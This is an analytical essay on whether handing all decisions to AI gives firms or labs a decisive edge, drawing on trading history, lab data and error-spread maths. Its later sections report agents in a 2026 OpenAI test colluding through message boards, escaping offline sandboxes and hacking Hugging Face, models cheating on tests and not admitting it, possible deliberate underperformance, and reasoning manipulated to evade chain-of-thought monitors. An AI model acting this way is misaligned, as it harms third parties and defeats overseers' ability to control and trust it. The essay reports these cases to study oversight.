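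None of this isolates the effect of full delegation. During the period METR studied, people at Anthropic still set the main research directions and made the large go/no-go decisions, and METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. The doubling therefore happened at a company that, like B, kept people in charge of the most important decisions. It is good evidence that a developer can speed up a great deal while people keep those decisions, but it doesn't show how much more Anthropic would gain by handing them to AI, which no comparable company has done.

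### OpenAI's pretraining loss

A second set of data looks more dramatic. OpenAI's chief scientist published a record of the company's pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on text from OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

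That doesn't mean OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast. The ratio is so high partly because the earlier line was nearly flat. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses, although the later model is far more capable (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Most of the progress in those years came from later stages of training. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*).

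Broader capability indices don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. The amount of test text is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

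Even if the break is real, AI need not have caused it. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the commenter gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described the model from around March 2026 similarly. If gw is right, the sharp fall is largely a one-off gain from clearing this backlog, spread over several models. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat, and it should remain so until OpenAI publishes how much computing and AI labour went into each model.

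The loss curve is even less informative about delegation than METR's study of Anthropic. It shows how good each model was, but not who chose the experiments or approved the training runs. A company that delegated everything to AI could produce the same curve as one that had bought a great many chips.

### How rivals shorten a lead

OpenAI's lead in reasoning models didn't last. By nostalgebraist's account, it dominated the frontier for a while after 2024, until Anthropic got a similar acceleration about a year later and overtook it. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed more quickly. In January 2025, it released R1, a model anyone could download that was comparable to o1-preview, the first reasoning model OpenAI had released four months earlier.

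Followers can save time in several ways. They can read published research, learn from a product launch that something is possible, or hire people who know how the leader did it. They can also use distillation, training their own model on a stronger model's answers to gain some of its abilities without repeating the research behind them. A follower that steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, gets the whole model at once, but not the skill to build the next one.

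Followers' progress is visible in open-weight models such as R1, which anyone can download. R1 came out about four months after o1-preview. If capability doubles every four months, a lag that long means the leader is twice as capable. Followers may also train their models to do well on benchmarks, which would make them look closer to the leader than they are.

The lag between public releases can also understate a lone delegator's lead, because the leader may have better models that it hasn't released. OpenAI's loss data include an internal model that is clearly ahead of GPT-6.2, its best public one. If a leader keeps its best model to itself for six months, a follower that is three months behind the public frontier is nine months behind the leader. At today's pace, that gap amounts to 4.8 times the capability. With monthly doublings it would be 512 times, which is too large to interpret precisely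 but would leave the follower's models hopelessly outclassed.

Secrecy would also lengthen the follower's three months, because rivals can't distil a model they can't query. Anthropic redacted parts of the METR report to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's losses gave competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. A leader that hides its work could probably hold a longer lead than public releases suggest.

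Secrecy can't keep every discovery from rivals, though. Staff leave, spies steal, and rivals with similar chips and AI can make the same discoveries independently. Automated research could help them, because their AI researchers can search for the missing idea too. A company that withholds its best model also gives up sales that would pay for more chips. It can sell an older model instead, but it will lose some customers to competitors selling something better. A state funding the work from taxes could withhold its best model for longer.

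Leaders might also agree to slow down. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to "slow the pace" in September 2026. Pachocki has proposed common limits on pretraining loss, which each company would promise not to pass until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. A leader waiting at a limit would lose some of its lead as its rivals caught up. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes shared measures but points out that loss does not capture gains from reinforcement learning. Companies could therefore keep improving their models through later training, or use the wait to find better methods, as Lorica notes. A leader that did either would keep part of its lead, though the loss measure would not show it.

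### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

A lead in software doesn't automatically bring a lead in factories, energy or weapons. Davidson considers the wider economy in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) and argues that a country might come to dominate world output through economic growth, without conquering anyone.

Under ordinary growth, a head start takes a long time to become a decisive lead. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If its economy grew at 20% a year and everyone else's at 10%, it would need nearly 13 years to match the rest of the world combined and 38 years to reach a 90% share. If it grew at 50% instead, it would reach those points in three and a half years and eleven years. Both cases assume that nobody else adopts whatever is making the leader grow faster during that time.

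Davidson's argument relies on growth that speeds up as an economy advances. The leader then grows faster than its followers just because it is further along, even if they all go through the same stages. Suppose annual growth rises from 5% to 10%, 20%, 40% and finally 80%, where it stays, and one country is a year ahead of the others. By the time the others reach 80%, the leader's economy has grown relative to theirs by a factor of 1.8/1.05, or about 1.7. The intermediate stages cancel out because every country goes through them. A country that began with a quarter of world output would end with 36%, a large gain but well short of dominance.

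Much faster growth changes the result. If the economy eventually doubles every four months, growing eightfold in a year, a one-year lead multiplies the leader's size relative to its rivals by 7.6 and gives it 72% of world output. A two-year lead would give it about 95%, even if growth never rose further. So a lead of ordinary length becomes decisive only if factories and power stations, as well as software, grow severalfold each year.

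An expansion like that would be hard to keep within one country. In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) distinguish a feedback loop in software alone from one that also includes chip design and the building of chip factories. They think the software loop would probably concentrate power in one country or company, while the full loop would spread it over many countries and industries. The most advanced chips already depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, whose owners can ask for a share of the proceeds or refuse to sell. A leader might eventually build its own replacements, but doing so would use up some of its lead.

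The hesitation formula applies to delegation by countries as well as companies. If a country's lead came only from removing human sign-off, its rivals would have to keep their approval rules for more than a year for that lead to reach even one year. They would have to do so while watching the country's economy double every few months.

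## What have firms gained by letting software decide alone?

The longest test of letting software decide without human approval has probably taken place on stock exchanges. Into the early 2000s, people arranged most trades. Software now does this, and the fastest firms, known as high-frequency traders, react to price changes within millionths of a second, too fast for a person to approve each trade. These firms have handed over only individual trades. People still write the software, choose the strategies and decide how much money to risk.

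### How a speed race works

A futures contract that trades in Chicago and a fund whose shares trade in New York both follow the same index of 500 large American companies. When the Chicago price jumps, some sellers in New York still offer the fund at the old price for an instant. The first firm to buy from them takes all the profit. The sellers also race to cancel their offers before anyone accepts them.

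In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) attribute the race for speed to the way exchanges handle orders, one at a time and in order of arrival. Even if several firms with identical equipment see the same news at the same moment, one of them still comes first. They estimated that the Chicago–New York trade alone was worth about $75 million a year. The Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, reports that how long the median opportunity lasted fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, while its profitability stayed the same.

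Speed usually matters less than it does in high-speed trading. A distributor that handles purchases 5% faster than a rival gets through about 5% more of them. A trading firm that reacts in 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) is also 5% faster than one that takes 105, but it gets every trade that both firms go after.

### Who took the money

Ordinary market data leave out failed orders, so researchers could see who won a race but not who lost. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021) used the London Stock Exchange's complete message traffic, which Britain's financial regulator had requested. The 2.2 billion messages covered 43 trading days in 2015 and included the exchange's replies to firms that came too late. The researchers counted a race when at least two participants went for the same share at the same price at almost the same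 moment, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

Shares in each of the 100 largest companies averaged 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was 5 to 10 microseconds, and races made up 22% of all trading in those shares. Six firms won 82% of the races. The average prize was only about £2, but prizes totalled roughly £60 million a year in Britain and, by extrapolation, about $5 billion on the world's stock markets.

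Much of this money comes from slower traders, whose outdated offers the six firms accept before the traders can withdraw them. The races cost other investors about £5 for every £100,000 they trade, through slightly worse prices. Large investors have some reason to complain, since ending the races would cut this part of their trading costs by 17%. But a pension fund whose managers approve every purchase can easily afford the loss, and should care far more about whether it is buying the right shares. A human dealer who tried to make a living by posting prices on the exchange, however, would depend on winning races and would be in serious trouble, because machines would accept every offer the dealer was slow to withdraw.

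*Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) followed 16 high-frequency traders in 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014. A firm's revenue depended on its speed relative to rivals rather than on its reaction time as such. The five fastest firms, and especially the fastest, earned much more than the others. They won more trades but made no more on each krona traded. When the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections in 2011 and 2012, firms that became relatively faster did better, which suggests that speed itself raised revenue. The leaders were also hard to displace. New firms entered and reaction times fell, but revenue stayed just as concentrated, and the newcomers tended to be slower, earn less and leave.

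The fastest firms came to dominate a market, but it was a small part of finance. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the worldwide prize for winning these races reached about $7 billion in 2020, an unusually busy year. The racing firms had to share that and pay for their equipment and the occasional disastrous software failure. JPMorgan Chase alone made a profit of about $29 billion that year. The $7 billion leaves out futures, currencies and bonds, and high-frequency traders also earn money in other ways, so their total income is higher. But being a few microseconds faster doesn't help a firm attract depositors or judge which companies will do well over ten years. Winning one race also doesn't make the next prize bigger, so this lead doesn't compound as an AI developer's might.

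### If AI chose the strategy

Trading software makes a huge number of tiny decisions. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, a 2026 paper in the journal Strategy Science, examines what would happen if every firm in an industry let AI choose its business model, one of the largest decisions a firm makes. In the paper's mathematical model, each firm's AI has a catalogue of possible business models, perhaps trillions. The AI predicts how they would perform, picks one and learns only from that one's results.

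The industry eventually settles into a self-confirming equilibrium. Each AI predicts the results of its own choices almost perfectly and picks the option it forecasts to be best, but its forecasts for options it has never tried can be badly wrong. Suppose A's AI correctly forecasts a 6% return from wholesaling chips, and wrongly forecasts 3% from a repair service that would really earn 10%. It sticks to wholesaling, its forecasts keep coming true, and the mistake goes undetected. Profits can still be high, since each firm may have found a comfortable position that no rival wants to copy. But firms stop trying new business models long before they have tried them all.

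A manager can restart the search by adding something the catalogue lacked. But if profits are already good, the manager has little reason to take the risk, so B could get as stuck as A despite keeping a person in charge. The model also assumes that people can notice what is missing from the catalogue while the AI can't, which is open to doubt. The agents in Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models came up with all their own tests, though inventing a new kind of business is presumably harder. The paper also acknowledges that managers without any AI get stuck in the same way.

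Even a good strategy can fail if the people who carry it out don't accept it. *AI as Strategist* (Gans, 2025) treats a firm as a set of linked decisions. Each decision earns money if it suits the market, and each pair earns more if the two fit together. Suppose A has to choose which chips to stock and which customers to pursue. Getting either choice right is worth £1 million, and making the two fit is worth another £3 million. The AI correctly switches to chips for cars, but the sales team distrusts it and keeps courting phone makers, so A earns £1 million. If the sales team had followed the AI, A would have earned £5 million. If everyone had kept to the outdated plan of selling phone chips to phone makers, A would still have earned £3 million.

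A could avoid this by giving the AI formal authority over the sales team. Gans finds that such authority is most valuable where people disagree with the strategist and least valuable where they already trust it. In a magazine version of the paper, also called *AI as strategist*, he gives the example of a retailer whose store managers adopt the AI's stocking plans because they can see that its forecasts work. If he is right, B can get much of the benefit of AI's best decisions without giving it formal authority.

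But this reasoning has gaps. Gans's model doesn't include the time that approval takes, so B's four-hour wait doesn't put B at a disadvantage in it. A firm that had delegated everything would also use AI agents to sell, so it would have only customers and suppliers to persuade, not a sales team. Gans calls the paper a thought experiment. It assumes that AI is more analytical and people are more intuitive, which he describes as a caricature.

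He also considers competition between the two kinds of firm. An AI-run firm can make more believable commitments to expand, because rivals expect it to keep them. A firm with a human strategist would probably respond by making its products more distinctive. Both firms could end up investing more and earning less.

### What companies say they have gained

Few companies have come close to letting AI make all their decisions. In a survey for Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 57% of organisations used agents for multi-stage work, but only 16% used them for processes that span several teams or run from end to end.

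Anthropic's interviews at 58 American companies give a better idea of where the gains come from. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that all of the companies were Anthropic's customers and that the researchers chose them for variety, so the results may not hold for business in general. Among the uses of AI whose benefit interviewees described, 55% raised output, 19% cut costs and 7% mainly benefited employees, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) in *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026). Faisal adds that about half of the uses that raised output sped up or extended existing work, and the other half improved products or created new ones. Some companies moved staff to tasks AI couldn't do, such as reviewing code and making strategic decisions.

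One company in the interviews had a problem similar to B's. It gave its document reviewers an AI tool that it hoped would double their speed and cut the following year's hiring needs by more than 90%. Some reviewers now finish a document in two minutes, but others still take over ten, and managers have considered offering gift cards to encourage them. A slow reviewer who learned to work like a fast one could approve five times as many documents. If the fast reviewers are reading the documents properly, this would recover much of the lost time without removing anyone's sign-off.

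The companies closest to running on agents are start-ups. One spends 90% of its operating budget on AI and 10% on people, and six others estimated that without AI they would need four times as many staff on average. These savings are large, but they don't show how many decisions the founders still approve, or whether the start-ups are taking business from more cautious rivals. Anthropic has also seen gains beyond engineering. Wilmers and colleagues found that its salespeople each close more deals and that it processes more contracts. But people still have a lot to sort out among themselves, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

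Employees don't always pass the gains from AI on to the company. One executive who was interviewed found that staff were hiding how much time AI saved them so they could spend the ten spare hours a week walking their dogs. One worker said that helping to automate the job would be like building their own coffin. A firm with no employees wouldn't have this problem, which favours the actor that hands all its decisions to AI.

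Some companies have gone back to using people. The Swedish payments firm Klarna announced in 2024 that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In 2025 it began recruiting people for that work again, after its chief executive conceded that too much focus on cost had lowered quality. Klarna had time to notice and correct the problem, but a firm may not get that chance after a single ruinous purchase.

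Other projects failed even though the AI worked. 虎嗅网 describes an equipment maker that used AI to translate its product's interface into ten languages, then dropped the feature because it had no support staff who spoke them. A law firm planned to build its own recruitment dashboard with AI, but gave up after comparing the cost of maintaining it with the price of ready-made software, $30 to $100 a month.

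### When being first is everything

In high-frequency trading, a tiny lead in speed brings lasting dominance because the exchange gives the whole trade to whoever arrives first. Most business doesn't reward speed this way. A customer who needs 500 chips by Thursday doesn't care whether the distributor took a second or four hours to decide, and will often buy from whoever is cheaper. If delegating decisions to AI lowers distributor A's costs, A can undercut distributor B until other distributors use AI in the same way. They will then cut their prices too, and customers will get most of the savings. Something similar seems to have happened on stock exchanges, where trading costs fell as machines replaced people, mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s.

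Chip distribution includes both kinds of contest. After a factory fire, the spare stock goes to whoever orders first, so A gets it every time. Suppose such scrambles bring in 5% of the two firms' combined profits, and A and B split the rest equally. A then ends up with 52.5% and B with 47.5%, which is enough to keep B in business. If scrambles brought in 60%, A would take 80%, and B might soon go out of business.

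Sellers and regulators can also reduce the advantage of being first. Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then process them together at a single price. A firm that is 5 microseconds faster than its rival would then benefit only if news broke within a particular 5-microsecond window before the deadline, which would happen about once in 20,000 times. A chip maker could similarly take orders until the end of the day and divide the spare stock among everyone who asked. A's head start of nearly four hours would then usually give it no advantage. Aquilina and colleagues note that firms profiting from the speed race have a strong incentive to keep the current rules, and A would have the same incentive to oppose the chip maker's change.

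## How do errors spread when nobody checks decisions?

Distributor A places bad orders as quickly as good ones. B's manager catches some mistakes before they take effect, such as the order for six years' worth of obsolete parts. At A the same mistakes go through, and the harm depends on how far they spread before something stops them. A mistake can spread when later decisions build on it, when copies of the same model also make it, or when the AI repeats it until someone notices.

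### Chains, copies and repetition

As in the O-ring model, one bad step can spoil a whole job. If an agent gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time, the job succeeds only 37% of the time. A reviewer who fixes 80% of the mistakes as they happen raises that to 82%. Real agents often do better than these figures because they repair many of their own mistakes, for example when their code fails a test.

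Purchasing has fewer such tests. A's model misreads the supplier's notice and buys six years of stock. A second agent then rents more space because the shelves are full, and a pricing agent cuts prices to clear them. Each later decision is sensible given the one before it, so someone who checked only the price cut would find nothing wrong.

Copies of one model also tend to fail together. If A had 100 human buyers who each handled one notice a day and independently misread 1% of them, it would average about one bad order a day. It would get five or more in a day less than once in 200 days. A hundred copies of a model might also misread 1% of notices. But if they all misread the same wording, and suppliers use that wording one day in 100, A gets no bad orders for months and then 100 at once. The average is the same, but A needs a far larger reserve to survive the bad day. If the reviewer is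 another copy of the model, it will probably misread the notice too.

Where a fault keeps repeating, the damage is roughly

actions per hour × hours until someone stops them × harm per action

Removing human sign-off increases the number of actions an actor takes per hour, and faults may also take longer to spot because fewer people are looking. If an actor acts three times as fast as its rival and takes twice as long to spot the same fault, it will take six times as many faulty actions before it does so.

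### When speed is worth the mistakes

Suppose each decision earns 1 unit, but 1% of decisions also cause a failure that costs L. A, which delegates every decision to AI, makes three decisions in the time B makes one, but B's manager catches 80% of the failures. A then earns 3(1 − 0.01L) while B earns 1 − 0.002L. These are equal when L is about 71, so A earns more unless a failure costs more than about 71 times what an ordinary decision earns. If a typical purchase earns £500, the threshold is about £36,000.

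More generally, if p is the share of decisions that fail and k is the share of failures that human sign-off catches, the break-even cost is

L* = (R − 1) / (p(R − 1 + k))

Raising the speed ratio R helps A only to a limited extent. The break-even cost is 43 when R is 1.6 and 93 when R is 10.9, and no amount of speed can raise it above 100. Beyond that point, A's average decision loses money, so acting faster increases its losses. B stays profitable until L reaches 500. Better decisions help A much more. If only 0.1% of them fail, the break-even cost rises to 714.

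The example assumes that a failure costs both firms the same. Suppose instead that a fault repeats until someone notices, and that both firms take equally long to notice. The fault then costs A three times as much as B, because A acts three times as fast, and the break-even cost of a failure to B falls from 71 to about 23.

Averages are also a poor guide when a single failure can destroy an actor. A firm with a 1% risk of ruin each month has a 30% chance of ruin within three years and a 70% chance within ten. Suppose delegation lets A grow by 3% a month but exposes it to this risk, while B grows by 1% a month with no risk of ruin. If A survives for three years, it will be twice B's size. A's average size, counting ruin as zero, will be 1.4 times B's, despite the 30% chance that A has failed.

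An investor with shares in fifty firms might therefore want all of them to delegate their decisions to AI, as long as they don't all use the same model and fail in the same month. A's owner has only one firm and may prefer B's slower growth. A government has even less reason to accept a 30% chance of losing the country. An actor that delegates alone can gain a decisive advantage only if it survives.

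### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, was nearly ruined in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. In its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the SEC, the US stock-market regulator, traces the loss to a software update made over the preceding days. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the function that signalled to this program that an order was complete, and had never retested the program.

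Starting at 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that named the old program. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The new software reused a switch that had once activated the old program, so when customers' orders reached the eighth server, the old program started and didn't stop. It made 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second, while processing 212 small orders.

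Senior staff saw large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing in Knight's systems blocked further orders once the account passed that limit. Engineers then removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which activated the old program there too. By the time Knight stopped sending orders, it had a net $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold a net $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The loss nearly bankrupted Knight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and within a year its parent company had merged with the trading firm GETCO.

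The average loss was only about $115 a trade, so a person making one such trade a minute for 45 minutes would have lost about $5,000.

Knight Capital's trading software followed fixed rules, and a modern AI agent might have noticed that it had already filled the orders. But people were watching the software, and one of their repairs made the problem worse. Nobody could have approved 1,500 trades a second. The SEC argued that a second check of the update could have prevented the failure, and it faulted Knight for having no automatic stop when the firm's total exposure passed a set limit. An actor that hands all its decisions to AI could install such a stop and have another AI check its updates. Knight's failure therefore supports hard limits on what software may do more than it supports human approval of every action.

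Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million after a system kept using test data once the market opened. Knight fixed that fault without considering whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

### The flash crash, 2010

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, trading programs did roughly what their owners had built them to do. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary of the official report by the SEC and the CFTC, the American securities and futures regulators. At 2:32 p.m., when investors were already worried about Greek debt, a mutual fund company began selling $4.1 billion of futures on an index of 500 large American companies. It had set its software to make up 9% of trading volume, whatever the price.

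High-frequency traders bought some of these contracts and soon began selling them to one another. That raised the trading volume, so the fund company's software sold faster. In about 15 seconds, the high-frequency traders traded 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The fund company finished its sale in 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size had taken it more than five hours, using some manual trading and software that took account of price.

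The futures price fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. Buyers began to return during the pause, and the price stabilised and then recovered.

Pauses had the opposite effect in the shares of individual companies. Many trading firms' systems had stopped separately so that staff could work out what was happening. Some firms then left the market, and others went back to manual trading but couldn't keep up. So few buyers remained that some shares sold for a penny. A rival that keeps humans in charge may protect itself by stopping to let them think, but make a crash worse for everyone else.

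Most prices had recovered by about 3 p.m., and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. An armed force can't undo a strike like the one that hit a school in Minab, Iran, in 2026.

Badly designed software may not have been the only cause. The CFTC (2015) alleged that Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in Britain, had helped create the conditions for the crash by manipulating the same futures. According to the CFTC, he later admitted manipulating them on the day of the crash.

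### OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026

A failure at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how mistakes can spread among AI agents. The company was testing how well its models could hack, with reduced safeguards and without the automated monitors it used on much of its other work. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were set up to work separately and offline, but they found a way to leave one another messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services.

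METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research examined the agents' records (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They found that between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used the shared message board to help each other cheat on the test, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

A false belief drove much of the agents' attack on Hugging Face. Many agents had already worked out the answers by cheating, but after reading a paper about the test, they thought the scoring software would reject answers reached that way. Some kept attacking for days to get around this supposed check. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

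Approval from another agent gave no protection. One agent hesitated because its instructions didn't cover attacking a real company, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but the others carried on.

People also missed several chances to stop the agents. A team at OpenAI noticed some of the messages and forbidden internet use in late May. An alert on 27 June led staff to the message board, but they decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the security team rebuilt the affected system, which incidentally wiped the messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, and within days they had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring raised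 its next alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was responsible.

The damage to Hugging Face seems to have been limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. OpenAI mostly lost time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

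If all progress at OpenAI had stopped for two weeks, its models would have been about 8% less capable than otherwise, assuming that capability doubles every four months. That estimate may be too high because other work continued, or too low because the largest run was delayed for longer. A loss of this size would reduce, but not end, the lead of an actor that was alone in handing all its decisions to AI. OpenAI's expanded monitoring, which continues after the pause, also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

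OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company improved those monitors using its investigation of the incident, and they may do worse on behaviour it hasn't seen before. Staff now have 30 minutes to establish that one of the most severe alerts is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't. It eventually wants severe alerts to shut agents down automatically, and an actor that hands all its decisions to AI could do the same.

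Anthropic and Meta have also reported that their models escaped test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

### How often agents break the rules

In the break-even example, an assumed 1% of decisions fail, but agents break the rules far more often on some tasks. Britain's AI Security Institute gave hacking tasks to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic and found cheating in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

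If we count each run as one decision and each instance of cheating as a failure, the break-even cost would be about 9 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which cheated least, and about 5 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which cheated most. These figures are only illustrative, because cheating in a test may be harmless and an honest misreading can be ruinous. Still, the choice of model could easily matter more to A than doubling its speed.

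Asking the models about their cheating afterwards was of limited use. The UK AI Security Institute found that they didn't consistently admit to it and described it as wrong less than half the time.

Deliberately poor work could be even harder to detect than cheating. Suppose a model was trained to avoid a certain kind of research, even unintentionally, and did such work badly without saying so. A company that had handed over its research could easily mistake the results for evidence that the problem was hard, and abandon a promising line of work. A second opinion from another copy of the model probably wouldn't help, because the copy would have the same tendency.

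### Better models and AI reviewers

A defender of delegation can reply that these are the failures of 2026 models and that later ones will make fewer. Anthropic's experience supports this for ordinary mistakes. Over a year, its staff corrected Claude or took over from it partway through a task at a steadily falling rate, even on the most complex and open-ended work.

The UK institute found no relationship between a model's capability and its tendency to cheat, according to CyberScoop, which adds that more capable models could learn to cheat more effectively. A can reasonably expect its next model to misread fewer notices, but it can't assume the model will also be more honest about its work.

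AI can also check the decisions of other AI systems, and it sometimes catches what people miss. Hugging Face first detected the intrusion with the help of AI, then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its public chatbot site, and found that automated review of every code change would have caught about a third of those bugs before release.

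Anthropic's figure shows what AI review can add to existing checks, not how well AI would do alone. Suppose programmers introduce 100 bugs, existing checks catch 80 and the other 20 cause incidents. AI review would catch about seven of those 20. If it replaced the existing checks, the result would also depend on how many of the 80 it caught, which Anthropic's analysis didn't measure.

In the break-even example, an instant AI reviewer that caught a third of A's failures would raise the break-even cost from 71 to 111. If B also used the reviewer, and it caught a third of the failures B's manager missed, the break-even cost would fall only to 107. If an AI reviewer caught 80% of failures by itself, as the manager does, A would earn more than B at any failure cost low enough for B to make a profit.

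Automated review can stop errors from spreading only if the reviewer recognises them. Many automated monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned that this method is becoming less reliable. Advanced models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can manipulate their written reasoning, and models can now complete some complex tasks without writing any. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to become an increasingly important limit on AI progress.

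## Can rivals predict and exploit a fully automated actor?

A misread notice costs the company money even when nobody intends harm. An opponent can also work out which situations A's model handles badly and create them on purpose, as often as doing so is profitable. How much A can lose this way depends on the exploitability of its policy, which is what an opponent gains from the best response to it. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) counts only the gain above the game's minimax value, the result if neither side makes a mistake.

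### Two warehouses and one guard

Suppose A keeps equally valuable stock in a north and a south warehouse but has only one guard. Each night a thief picks a warehouse, and succeeds if the guard is at the other. If the guard is always at the north warehouse, a thief who notices this goes south and succeeds every time. If the guard chooses by coin toss each night, the thief succeeds half the time whichever warehouse he picks. If the guard is at the north warehouse on 60% of nights, the thief goes south and succeeds on 60% of nights.

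If the guard goes north with probability p, a thief who knows p can succeed with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. This is smallest when p is one half. Minimax play means choosing the policy with the least bad worst case, and here it caps the thief's success rate at 50%. The 60:40 policy lets the thief exceed that cap by 10 percentage points, which is its exploitability. The guard who never moves has an exploitability of 50 points. A could publish its coin-tossing policy without helping the thief, provided the thief can't see how the coin lands.

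The best mix depends on how much each warehouse holds. If the north warehouse holds three times as much stock as the other, the guard should be there three nights in four. The thief can then expect the same haul from either place (a one-in-four chance at 3 units, or a three-in-four chance at 1). If the guard chose by coin toss, the thief would go north and expect twice as much.

Some games don't require randomising. In chess or Go, both players see the whole board, so a perfect player could announce its strategy in advance without doing any worse. Go players can be exploited only because they make mistakes. Randomising protects A from an opponent who guesses where the guard will be, but not from one who has found something the model gets wrong.

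### How an opponent learns the policy

The simplest way to predict A is to watch what it does. Obvious habits show up within days, but it takes about 100 nights to tell, with reasonable confidence, a guard who splits 60:40 between two options from one who splits 50:50. A supplier that fills 100 of A's orders a day could learn an equally slight habit in a day. Speed therefore makes A easier to predict, because rivals can learn the habits of a firm that acts three times as often in a third of the time.

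On stock exchanges, a large investor usually has software split a big order into small ones. If the software buys the same amount every minute, another trader can spot the pattern, buy first and sell to the investor at a higher price. Suppose the investor wants 100,000 shares at £10, and traders catch on after the first 10,000 and push the price up by two pence. The rest of the order then costs £1,800 more. Varying the size and timing of the orders makes them harder to anticipate. The fund company's software in the 2010 flash crash followed a more dangerous rule, since anyone who raised the trading volume could make it sell faster.

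Opponents can also feed the software false information. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes an experiment in which a trading agent, trained only to make money, learned to mislead others about the market by manipulating a financial benchmark. Another experiment studied spoofing, which is faking demand by placing orders one doesn't intend to fill. Spoofers could adapt to evade better and better detectors, but their spoofing became less effective each time. A detector can therefore be useful even if it never catches every spoofer.

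An opponent may be able to predict A's decisions without observing A. If A uses a commercial model, a supplier can license the same one, describe a factory fire to it a thousand times and see what it buys, all without A knowing. The supplier's copy is only a rough guide to A's behavior because it lacks A's instructions and records. Someone who also steals those, or gets the model's weights, has a much better guide. Anyone who can run a copy can also train another AI to compete against it.

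### The Go experiments

Wang and colleagues trained a program, the adversary, to exploit KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public and far better than any human. They could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. KataGo had learned by playing against itself. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would look for weaknesses instead of imitating KataGo's style.

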